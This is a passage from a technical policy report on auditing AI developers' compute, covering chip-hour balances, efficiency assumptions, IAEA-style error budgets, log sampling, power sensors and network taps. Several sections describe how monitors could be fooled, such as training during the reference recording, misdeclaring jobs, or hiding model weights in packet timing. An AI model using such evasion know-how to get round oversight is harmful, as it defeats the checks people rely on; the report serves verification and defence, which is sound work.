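Counting the operations, the other half of the method, is harder. Baker and colleagues propose measuring the chips' power draw over time and multiplying the energy used by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that this second figure varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and the voltage. The developer controls all of these, and a power meter doesn't record any of them. The same power reading can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many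 that each use little. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation a developer could hide.

Even cooling affects training speed. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. For a hypothetical run of 125 million chip-hours, that is equivalent to 1.25 to 2.5 million chip-hours.

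If the auditor can only tell that a given amount of energy is consistent with several kinds of work, the developer can declare whichever kind suits its purposes. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with two servers. In a given period, one can do 100 units of job X or 200 units of job Y, and the other can do 200 units of X or 100 of Y. The developer claims that each server did its slower job, for a total of 100 units of X and 100 of Y. In fact, each did its faster job, for a total of 200 units of X and 200 of Y, so half the work is undeclared. The auditor can counter this by rejecting any declared allocation that would have produced more if the servers had swapped jobs. Honest developers would rarely object, because they already have an incentive to assign work to the servers that do it best.

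### Method C: match the physical signature

In Method C, the auditor records how a declared job affects the hardware, for example its pattern of power use or network traffic over time. The auditor then credits only the chip-hours that show the expected pattern:

credited chip-hours = chip-hours whose physical signature matches a verified job

This method needs no assumption about efficiency. If the hypothetical run was slow and really took 125 million chip-hours, all of those chip-hours should show its signature, and the honest developer gets full credit. But the auditor must know what the signature looks like. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor run the job on similar chips in a secure facility, or that the developer predict the signature from a model of the job.

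*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more practical version. An inspector gets temporary access to the developer's code, confirms that the chips are running an approved job, and records the sensor readings. After that, the inspector monitors only the sensors and asks to see the code again if the readings change. The inspector would have to return whenever the developer made major changes to its software, so the method works best for a training run that lasts weeks or a service that runs the same model every day. It would work poorly for the hypothetical developer's 20 million chip-hours of experiments, which might consist of thousands of short jobs that each produce different readings.

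A dishonest developer would try to fit the declared job into fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern of power use. It could register a slow version of its training software, later switch to a faster one, and make the power use of its secret work resemble the original pattern. Baker and colleagues do not know how feasible this is and suggest testing it. The original recording is another weak point. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found that a monitor can miss hidden training without any warning if the operator was already training during the recording.

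### Combining the methods

Method C can strengthen Method A. If the developer changed its software to exceed the MFU that the auditor assumed, the signature would probably change too. An auditor might therefore credit the invented run with 125 million chip-hours at 40% MFU, as long as its signature continues to match the one from a supervised test.

Methods A and B are harder to combine for training than for inference, because their cautious assumptions conflict only in training. Under Method A, the auditor assumes that the developer used the most efficient settings. Under Method B, the most cautious assumption is that the developer did no recomputation. But for a large model, avoiding recomputation can force engineers to use less efficient settings, or the model may not fit in memory. An auditor who applied both assumptions to the same run would hold the developer to a standard that nobody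 could meet.

Some chips may not need a conversion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could answer text queries but couldn't efficiently exchange the data needed for a large joint training run. The auditor could then rule out such a run without knowing how efficient the chips were. The limits would hinder some legitimate services, such as video generation, and better techniques for training over slow connections could make the limits useless.

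### Honest but inefficient developers

Many legitimate training jobs run well below 40% MFU. Pedersen and colleagues found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks across a collection of large internal clusters, below the 35 to 50% they describe as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU. In a separate sample of 608 training jobs, the average was 25.1%. The 49 jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while nine jobs on 5,888 chips averaged 13.6%. An auditor who assumed 40% MFU for a job that ran at 25.1% would account for only 63 of every 100 chip-hours it used.

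Suppose the hypothetical developer had run its project at 25% MFU. In 125 million chip-hours, it would have completed 1.125 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.8 × 10^26. An auditor who assumed 50% MFU would estimate that the project used only 62.5 million chip-hours. The unexplained remainder would then be 67.1 million chip-hours, a third of the developer's available compute, even though the developer had hidden nothing.

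The causes of low efficiency can be trivial. Pedersen and colleagues describe a case in which someone had left a debugging option on in the software for a robotics model, making the chips wait for extra checks whenever they exchanged data. Removing the option raised measured utilisation 2.5-fold. If an auditor had judged the earlier run by the later speed, 60% of its chip-hours would have been unexplained, and the developer would not have known why.

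Errors in the declared FLOP can hide a gap between available and declared compute, or reverse it. Another team reported an MFU of 54.27% on a 288-chip job, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the fleet. The software had used the wrong size for some of the model's layers and overstated the FLOP by about a factor of three. The corrected MFU was 18.45%. For every 100 chip-hours the job used, an auditor who assumed an MFU of 40% would have credited the team with 136 based on the wrong FLOP count. With the right count, the auditor would have credited only 46, and the team would have seemed to be hiding more than half its work. The auditor should therefore recalculate the FLOP from the model's design before questioning the assumed MFU.

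### How to reduce the error

Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies. The simplest is for the auditor to assume the best MFU that developers can achieve in practice. Assuming 100% would prevent developers from hiding work by running more efficiently than the auditor expects, but it would account for only 50 million chip-hours of the hypothetical run and leave 79.6 million unexplained. A realistic figure such as 50% would leave 29.6 million. The auditor could narrow the gap further by setting the figure separately for each type of model, chip and network.

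If the developer falls short of the assumed MFU, someone could help it make its software more efficient. Developers have a reason to accept because faster software saves them money, and Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could pay for the help. Between rival states, this would amount to a transfer of technology. Between companies, it could expose trade secrets. An auditor who tuned the developer's software would also later be checking the results of its own advice, so a separate firm would be a better choice. Help comes too late for a finished run, and the developer would still have to show that the inefficiency was real, for example with the old software and its logs.

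For Method B, the two sides could agree on a maximum ratio of HFU to MFU before the run begins. A developer that wanted to recompute more would have to ask first. The strictest limit would be 1, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training much less efficient. The loss would be greatest for the largest models. Tao and colleagues, for example, needed recomputation to fit their 1.2-trillion-parameter model in the memory of 512 chips.

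The auditor can also measure MFU instead of assuming it, by briefly running the training software and timing it. A dishonest developer might supply a version slowed by unnecessary calculations, so the auditor would also have to inspect the code. Pedersen and colleagues' method takes less work because it uses counters built into Nvidia's chips and needs no changes to the software. In controlled tests on single matrix multiplications, its estimates, once corrected for padding, were within two percentage points of the true utilisation in at least 95% of cases for every chip and number format.

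Two percentage points still correspond to about 6 million chip-hours of the hypothetical run. Because the counters include repeated operations, the result is closer to HFU than to MFU, and the auditor still has to allow for recomputation. The developer also controls the chips that produce the readings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure processor beside each chip that could support verifiable claims about how much computation went into a model, but this hardware would first have to be built and installed.

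### Work that is not AI

AI chips can also run other compute-intensive jobs, such as climate simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move. Such jobs may use little of a specialised AI company's compute, but could use a large share of a cloud provider's or national laboratory's.

Method A works badly for these jobs because its standard formulas don't apply. A simulation has no training tokens, and its software may use different parts of the chip than AI training does. By Pedersen and colleagues' figures, an H100 can do 16-bit matrix arithmetic about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If a simulation kept H100s fully busy with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for 2 million chip-hours, an auditor who divided its FLOP by the 16-bit peak would account for only about 135,000 chip-hours and leave more than 1.8 million unexplained.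 Counters that measure only the matrix units would barely register the job.

Accepting the developer's description without checking it would create a loophole, because the developer could label a secret training run as a physics simulation. Baker and colleagues list several alternatives. The developer could move the work to ordinary processors, which takes it out of the compute balance, or do the same task with a neural network, so that the auditor can check it like any other AI job. Neither is always practical, since rewriting a climate model for an audit, for example, would demand a lot of the developer.

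Otherwise, the auditor has to check the work itself. For a simulation that saves its state at regular intervals, the auditor can pick two consecutive saved states at random and repeat the calculation between them. For a search through millions of possible drugs, the auditor can reanalyse a random sample. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to check, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, because the results prove that someone did the calculations. The auditor could also read the code, or look at how data moves between the chips, to confirm that the job is not AI. If the work isn't sensitive, the developer can show it to the auditor.

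After confirming the type of work, the auditor still needs to estimate how many chip-hours it required. An inefficient simulation causes the same problem as an inefficient training run, but its normal speed is harder to estimate because there are fewer comparable jobs. The auditor would probably have to time a sample of the simulation on the same type of chip and scale up the result. This may not be worth the effort for small jobs, so the developer would do better to keep non-AI work on separate machines from the start.

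## Deciding how large a gap is meaningful

The hypothetical developer cannot account for 4.6 million chip-hours. It may have used them to train an undeclared model, or one of the other figures in the balance may be slightly wrong. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how large the errors in those figures usually are. Compute auditing is too new to have a record of such errors, but nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem for decades.

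### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, compares the nuclear material that a plant should hold with the amount it does hold. It calls the difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If the operator measures only 117 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

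At a site that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, some MUF is normal because every quantity in the equation is a measurement. The IAEA combines these measurement uncertainties into a standard error for MUF, the typical size of its error. If the errors follow a bell curve and no material has been diverted, MUF will be within two standard errors of zero about 95% of the time. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants and 1% at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, based on operating experience from the 1970s.

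Whether an error matters depends on how much material someone would need to do harm. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. In 1977, an advisory group proposed numerical goals for detecting the loss of such a quantity, but it intended them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

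### False alarms and missed diversions

The inspector has to choose how much MUF will trigger an investigation. A low alarm level catches more diversions but also leads to more investigations of honest operators. With an alarm level of 1.645 standard errors, an honest plant will trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. A diversion of exactly that size would be caught only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the diversion has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

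smallest reliably detectable diversion = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error = 3.29 × standard error

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes how the IAEA once used this formula to set realistic goals for large plants. Diversions smaller than these goals may still trigger an alarm, but the inspector cannot count on it.

The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as a typical false alarm rate, chosen to limit how many discrepancies inspectors must investigate. Lyman argues for accepting more false alarms, as airports do in security screening, because a missed diversion could be catastrophic. For compute, the right rate depends partly on what follows an alarm. If the auditor only asks for more records, a rate of 5% seems tolerable. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten honest developers every quarter would raise about two false alarms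 a year. That would be too many if each one forced a developer to shut down its chips.

### When the plant is too large

Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, shows the limits of this method. Lyman cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who assumed a 1% measurement error and one stocktaking a year. Under those assumptions, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. One significant quantity, the loss they wanted to detect, was only about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through the plant each year, so the measurement error was about ten times as large.

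The IAEA responded by adding other kinds of evidence. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes about 70 surveillance camera systems, an on-site laboratory and a system that monitors solutions in 92 vessels. Inspectors also draw up a balance every seven to ten days. The report concludes that accountancy alone cannot meet the IAEA's goal at a plant of this size. At a small plant, it expects that conventional accountancy together with other established safeguards probably can.

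Errors also accumulated at an older Japanese plant in Tokai. In January 2003, government scientists said the plant should have extracted 206 kg more plutonium than it had since 1977. A few months later, the government revised the difference to 59 kg (*Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, The Japan Times, 2003). According to Lyman, the government attributed the other 147 kg to liquid waste, pieces of fuel cladding and radioactive decay, but it was unclear how it could know these amounts so precisely. The IAEA confirmed that past measurements had been inadequate but remained confident that nobody had diverted any material (*Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, UN News).

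The revised difference was less than 1% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, but it still equaled seven significant quantities. A small percentage can therefore be a poor guide to whether a gap matters.

### An error budget for the hypothetical developer

The same calculation works for compute if the auditor can estimate the error in each term of the balance. The standard errors below are illustrative assumptions.

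| Term | Chip-hours | Standard error | Share of combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 201.6 million | 2.0 million | 2% |
| Project's training run | 125 million | 12.5 million | 89% |
| Other declared uses | 60 million | 3.0 million | 5% |
| Idle time | 12 million | 2.4 million | 3% |

If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, so the auditor adds their squares (the variances) and takes the square root:

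√(2.0² + 12.5² + 3.0² + 2.4²) = 13.2 million chip-hours

With a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm level is 21.8 million chip-hours. The smallest diversion that the auditor would detect 95% of the time is 3.29 × 13.2 million, or about 43.5 million chip-hours. At 40% MFU, that is enough for 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the declared training run.

The actual remainder of 4.6 million chip-hours is far below the alarm level. If the developer had hidden nothing, errors would produce a remainder at least this large in more than a third of audits. But errors could also have concealed part of a diversion, so a small remainder does not prove that nothing is missing. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the remainder gives an upper limit of about 26 million chip-hours at 95% confidence. The auditor should report this limit alongside the remainder, because "2.3% unexplained" by itself makes the accounts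 sound more precise than they are.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the training run. Its standard error of 12.5 million chip-hours corresponds to an uncertainty of about four percentage points in MFU. If the auditor counted every chip perfectly, the smallest detectable diversion would fall only from 43.5 to 43.0 million chip-hours. Cutting the training run's standard error to 2.5 million would reduce the combined error to 5.0 million and the smallest detectable diversion to 16.5 million chip-hours, or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To achieve that, the auditor would need to know the MFU to within about 0.8 percentage points.

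The choice of false alarm rate matters less than this improvement.

| False alarm rate | Detectable diversion with the original error | Detectable diversion with the smaller project error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.9 million chip-hours | 12.4 million chip-hours |
| 5% | 43.5 million chip-hours | 16.5 million chip-hours |
| 1% | 52.5 million chip-hours | 19.9 million chip-hours |

An auditor who measured the run more precisely could reduce the false alarm rate to 1%, which would help honest developers, and still detect much smaller diversions than before.

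These figures apply only if the auditor has an independent estimate of what the run required. If the auditor accepts the developer's figure instead, the error has no statistical limit.

### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

Compute has no agreed significant quantity. The legal thresholds for training compute are candidates, but legislators chose them to decide which models to regulate, not to define a dangerous amount of hidden work. The choice of threshold greatly affects whether the auditor can reliably detect a gap of that size. At 40% MFU, 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, which the auditor would detect reliably even with the original error. But 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million, which is too little to detect reliably even with the smaller project error. Reliable detection would require a combined standard error of about 2.1 million chip-hours, and the inventory error alone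 is 2.0 million.

A fixed quantity would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little by comparison. An auditor would have to lower the significant quantity as training methods improved, while the fleets under audit kept growing.

Another difference is that plutonium can be measured again. Lyman reports that the MUF at a fuel factory in Tokai had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Much of the plutonium appeared to be stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments that measured it there had an uncertainty of about 15%, which on 69 kg is more than a significant quantity. After the discrepancy became public, the operator agreed to shut down the plant and recover the material. It spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the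 MUF was below 10 kg.

Recounting the chips would correct an error in the inventory but would not reveal what those chips did last month. The auditor can repeat a sample of the work or examine old records, but only if the developer kept the necessary data. The auditor therefore has to rely on records kept during the audit period for much of what inspectors at a nuclear plant can establish by taking stock again.

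Uncertainty about efficiency also makes a gap harder to interpret. Plutonium enters and leaves a plant as the same substance, so inspectors can measure both amounts in kilograms. A compute auditor has to convert FLOP to chip-hours using an MFU that the developer knows better than the auditor does, which lets the developer choose how much compute to hide. The bell curve describes honest errors, so it doesn't account for deliberate concealment.

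### Larger fleets

If the hypothetical developer had a million chips instead of 100,000 and every percentage error stayed the same, the combined standard error would be 132 million chip-hours. The smallest reliably detectable diversion would then be 435 million chip-hours, or 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer could hide ten times as much compute as with 100,000 chips.

A secret training run can stay the same size as the fleet grows, which makes it harder to detect. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would be more than five standard errors in the original fleet, and the auditor would almost certainly notice it. In the larger fleet, the same run would be about half a standard error, and the chance of an alarm would be only 13%, not much higher than the 5% chance when nothing is hidden.

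Leading developers already have much larger fleets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 34 times as much compute as the hypothetical fleet at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. At the same percentage error, a developer of that size could leave about 2 × 10^27 FLOP out of its accounts over 90 days before the auditor could count on detecting the omission. A company-wide balance would be useful mainly for finding very large omissions.

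Dividing the fleet into separately audited sites may help, depending on the source of the errors. Suppose the million chips are split equally among ten sites with independent errors. Some of the errors cancel when the auditor adds the sites together, so the combined standard error falls from 132 million chip-hours to about 42 million, and the detectable diversion falls from 435 million to about 138 million. But if the auditor uses the same wrong MFU at every site, the errors don't cancel and the detectable diversion stays at 435 million.

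### Shared errors and repeated audits

The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which vary between measurements, from systematic errors, which stay the same. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, for example, the amount of plutonium that arrived differed from the amount reactor operators said they had shipped. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that these differences included biases specific to each type of reactor. Measuring more fuel from the same type of reactor would not have averaged such a bias away.

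In a compute audit, a wrong peak speed would affect the estimates for both training and inference. If the errors for the project and the other declared uses always moved together in the hypothetical balance, the auditor would have to add them before squaring:

√(2.0² + (12.5 + 3.0)² + 2.4²) = 15.8 million chip-hours

The detectable diversion would rise from 43.5 to 52 million chip-hours. Shared errors can also cancel out. If the register includes 1,000 chips that do not exist and the developer reports them as idle for the whole period, available and idle compute are both too high by 2.16 million chip-hours, so the remainder is unaffected.

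A developer could hide a training run by doing a little of it each quarter and saving the partly trained model in between. Repeated audits make this harder. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "protracted diversion" and looks for it by adding up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods.

Suppose the developer hides 20 million chip-hours in each of four 90-day periods. With a 5% false alarm rate, each audit has a 45% chance of raising an alarm. If the audits' errors are independent, the sum of the four remainders has a standard error of 26.5 million chip-hours, twice that of a single audit, while the hidden total is four times as large, at 80 million. The auditor then has a 92% chance of detecting the hidden compute at the same false alarm rate. If all four audits share the same error, the standard error also quadruples, so the chance of detection remains 45%.

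Testing each quarter separately is a poor alternative, even if the errors are independent. The chance of at least one alarm would be about 91%, but an honest developer would also have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over the year.

Shorter audit periods mainly help the auditor detect a large diversion sooner. At the same percentage error, a two-week audit could reliably detect a diversion of about 6.8 million chip-hours within those two weeks. If a developer spread the same amount over three months, each two-week audit would probably miss it, so the auditor also needs to keep a running total.

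The running total is only as reliable as the error estimates behind it. Ehinger and Johnson write that when the IAEA introduced more frequent balances at Tokai, a major problem was the lack of reliable measurement uncertainties from the operator. Compute auditors would start with even less information. They could begin by timing many known jobs on different chips and recording how far their estimates were from the true chip-hours, separating random from systematic errors.

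Auditors should also be suspicious of remainders that are always close to zero. The IAEA warns that operators can adjust unverified entries, such as discarded material, to bring MUF to a desired value. A developer could adjust its reported idle time in the same way. With a standard error of 13.2 million chip-hours, an honest developer's remainder would fall within 1 million chip-hours of zero only about 6% of the time. Four such results in a row would be very unlikely if the errors were independent.

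### Sampling the log

A balance can reveal a job that the developer left out of its log, but not one that it logged under a false description. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between diversions that an operator hides in measurement error and those it hides by falsifying records. Inspectors have to measure individual containers to find falsified records, just as a compute auditor has to check individual log entries.

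A developer's log may have too many entries for the auditor to check them all, so the auditor takes a random sample. The sample should favor large entries, because if every entry had the same chance, the sample could miss one enormous false entry among thousands of tiny experiments. The auditor can number every chip-hour in the log, draw numbers at random and check the entry each one belongs to. An entry of 1 million chip-hours is then 1,000 times as likely to come up on each draw as an entry of 1,000.

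If 5% of the logged compute is falsely described, each draw has a 95% chance of missing it. The chance that all *n* draws miss is 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5% at 59 draws. With 59 draws, the auditor therefore has a 95% chance of drawing at least one false entry, and of detecting the deception if they recognise every false entry they draw. Detecting a smaller deception with the same probability requires more draws.

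| Share of logged compute falsely described | Draws for 50% detection | Draws for 90% detection | Draws for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the log, but the amount of compute each percentage represents does. In the hypothetical log of 185 million chip-hours, 5% is 9.25 million chip-hours, enough for 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. In a log ten times larger, the same 9.25 million would be 0.5%, and the auditor would need 598 draws to find it. As fleets grow, the auditor can therefore still detect the same amount of compute by drawing more samples. More work on a balance helps only if it reduces the error.

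The declared training run would take up about 40 of the 59 draws because it accounts for 68% of the logged chip-hours. The auditor should check the run separately, since it is too important to leave to random sampling, and sample only the other 60 million chip-hours. If the 9.25 million false chip-hours are all among those, they make up about 15% of the sampled compute, and 18 draws are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

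The roughly 30 non-capabilities projects that Dean and Larsen want companies to describe would be a sample of this kind. If 5% of the compute in that category were falsely described, 30 draws would have a 79% chance of including at least one false entry. The sample would provide no direct evidence about the rest of the log, including customer service, where a developer might prefer to hide a large job.

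Recognising a false entry is the hardest part. The IAEA calculates the chance of detection from the probability that inspectors select a false item and the probability that they identify it as false. If the compute auditor recognises only half the false entries drawn, 59 draws give a 78% chance of detection, and a 95% chance requires 119 draws. These figures assume that an auditor who misses one false entry might still recognise another. If the developer has prepared equally convincing code and data for all of them, more draws will not help.

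The developer must not know in advance which entries the auditor will check. It should submit a final copy of the log before the auditor draws the sample, and the auditor should choose the random numbers. Otherwise the developer could correct the selected entries or prepare evidence only for those.

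## Testing declarations with sensors, network records and repeated computation

An auditor who checks a random sample of log entries may not recognise a false one, because a dishonest developer can prepare convincing code and data to support it. The auditor therefore also needs evidence from outside the log. Instruments on power cables and network links, and the chips themselves, can supply some of this evidence. The auditor can also repeat part of the declared work on trusted machines.

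| Evidence | What the auditor captures | What it can establish | Main cost | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and power sensors | The electrical signal of a chip or server | Whether the chip is doing something other than its declared work | Probes, and supervised recordings of every declared job | Laboratory tests |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of all data entering and leaving | That the data shown later is the data that passed | A device on every link, and storage of the traffic | Designs |
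| On-chip telemetry | Counters, signed reports or answers to timed puzzles | How busy a chip is, or what software it loaded | Little equipment, but puzzles use chip time | Counters in daily use, puzzles experimental |
| Repeated computation | Inputs, results and saved states of sampled jobs | That a job gives the declared result, and roughly how much compute it needs | Trusted chips | Prototypes for inference |
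| Cryptographic proofs | A proof attached to a model's answer | That a particular model produced the answer | Many times the original compute | Research prototype |

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) combined several of these ideas in a plan to let governments check that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. Firmware, the basic software built into each chip, would occasionally record a hash of the model weights held in the chip's memory. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The developer would keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors would collect hashes from a sample of chips, ask the developer which training run each one came from, and repeat parts of that run to confirm that it produced those weights. Governments would also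 track chip sales, so that nobody could gather a large stock of chips that inspectors didn't know about.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips because a large run occupies many of them. Suppose a hidden run used 5,000 of the hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips, and each of those 5,000 recorded at least one hash during the run. A random sample of 59 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one with a hash from the run.

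Shavit's scheme requires firmware that the developer cannot alter. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that an auditor could add to existing data centres. It avoids relying on monitors inside the chips because new hardware takes years to arrive and nobody has found a way to prove that an advanced chip is free of sabotage.

### Current and power sensors

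The current a chip draws varies with its workload. Training, with its repeated forward and backward passes, produces a different electrical pattern from answering customers' queries. A sensor clamped around a supply cable can record this pattern without relying on the chip's software.

Kimpson used one Nvidia H200 to test whether such recordings could reveal undeclared training. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours across 62 runs. The runs covered idle time, inference, ordinary training, non-AI work and training disguised in five ways. The declared work was idle time and the two stages of inference, reading a prompt and generating an answer.

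The detector learned only from declared work, so it needed no examples of training. It divided the recording into five-second windows and scored each by how unusual it looked. Kimpson used a separate set of declared recordings to set the alarm threshold so that 5% of their windows would exceed it. This is the same approach as Method C, with a statistical model used to determine what counts as a match.

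The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing prohibited training, including disguised training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1% of idle windows. Kimpson measured detection of most kinds of disguised training on recordings used during development, so those detection rates are less independent than the false alarm rates.

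In a second test, which resembled continuous monitoring, the chip alternated between declared inference and training episodes lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. It detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours, which made most of the test easy. The monitor raised no alarm in the less than half an hour when the chip was generating answers, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would be too many for a large fleet. At that rate, monitors on each of the invented developer's 100,000 chips would send the auditor about 11,000 alarms an hour. An auditor looking for a large training run could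 ignore alarms unless they came from many connected chips at once, but Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

An alarm means only that the work does not match the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, and it could not distinguish that work from training. This limitation matters less for compute accounting than for enforcing a ban on training, because the auditor wants to find undeclared work of any kind.

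The detector's accuracy depends on its recordings, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the reference omits a kind of declared work entirely, the failure is obvious. When idle time was missing, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Other mistakes produce no warning. In one test, idle time was missing from the recordings used to train the detector but present in those used to set the threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

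A dishonest developer could cause the same silent failure by training during the reference recording. When 18 windows of training (90 seconds) were added to the 340 windows that set the threshold (less than half an hour), the monitor missed the least conspicuous hidden run entirely. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so an auditor who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working. Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that looks as much like declared work as possible.

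The recordings also need to cover several days. With a short recording from one day as the reference, the test flagged 29% of answer generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. A company that serves many models would need recordings of all of them, and Kimpson did not measure how the cost would grow.

The test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about a three-thousandth as many as the invented developer's model. Large training runs spread each model over thousands of chips. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and the test left out the type of disguise that had most weakened earlier detectors. The test shows that the current contains useful information, but it does not establish that a monitor could check a whole data centre.

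Earlier studies built classifiers from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model families, and that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% using readings from nine types of GPU. Detection fell to between 43 and 88% against some unfamiliar disguises, although an additional test by Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% in their study. Kimpson also tried two of their published classifiers on the H200 recordings. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training, while the other missed an entire run of disguised training. An auditor using a ready-made classifier could not have known in advance which of these errors to expect.

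### Network taps

A network tap copies or examines data as it passes through a cable. Its records can stop a developer from inventing a harmless history later, because the auditor already has hashes of the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an April 2026 paper by Naci Cankaya of the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab and four others, describes how to do this for an entire data centre. Every connection to the outside world passes through a "Secure Gateway Device", which hashes all incoming and outgoing data. The device sends only the hashes to the auditor, and the developer stores the data. Later, the auditor chooses some hashes, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it against the declared work.

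Both sides need protection against misuse of the equipment. The developer could hide messages in the technical fields of each data packet or in the timing of the packets, so the gateway overwrites those fields and changes the timing. The developer and the auditor jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs, so that neither can choose the result. The auditor might try to steal secrets through the equipment, so a passive optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives. The developer can then confirm that it contains only correct hashes.

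The design is for text services with outside customers, at data centres of 100,000 chips or more. It assumes that physical monitoring stops anyone from bypassing the gateway, for example with a hidden cable. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, using comparatively cheap parts. The paper includes no trial in a working data centre, so it assesses whether the design is feasible but doesn't show how often it would detect cheating.

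Storing text looks affordable. Streaming services typically add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token (a word or part of a word). If all of the invented developer's 14.4 trillion tokens were output, this would produce about 2.9 petabytes in 90 days, or enough to fill about 145 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

The same calculation shows why the gateway has to block hidden messages thoroughly. A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. The developer could smuggle it out over the 90 days by hiding one byte of it in every 2,900 bytes of that traffic.

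A tap at the edge of the data centre also cannot reveal a secret training run in progress. It makes the results hard to move out of the building, but 25 million chip-hours could still go into a model that stayed inside. Additional taps between the servers could capture data from the computation itself. *A system overview* proposes collecting enough evidence to link every forward pass to the hardware that processed it and the time it was processed. Capturing data between servers is more demanding because it moves much faster there than it leaves the building.

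That paper proposes building each tap from several simple devices from different suppliers and comparing their hashes. The target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and the target installation time is weeks or months. These are requirements for a system that governments and companies might accept, not measurements of an existing system.

Random checks can be sparse if the developer badly wants to avoid being caught. *A system overview* argues that a state secretly evading an agreement has to defeat every layer of monitoring each time, because a single detection is enough to expose it. This argument holds only if the penalty outweighs the gain from cheating and auditors can tell cheating from a broken device.

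### Readings from the chips

Chips already record how much work they are doing, and some of this telemetry is easy to collect, such as the counters Pedersen and colleagues used to measure utilisation. These readings are useful when the developer is honest. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of a server can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

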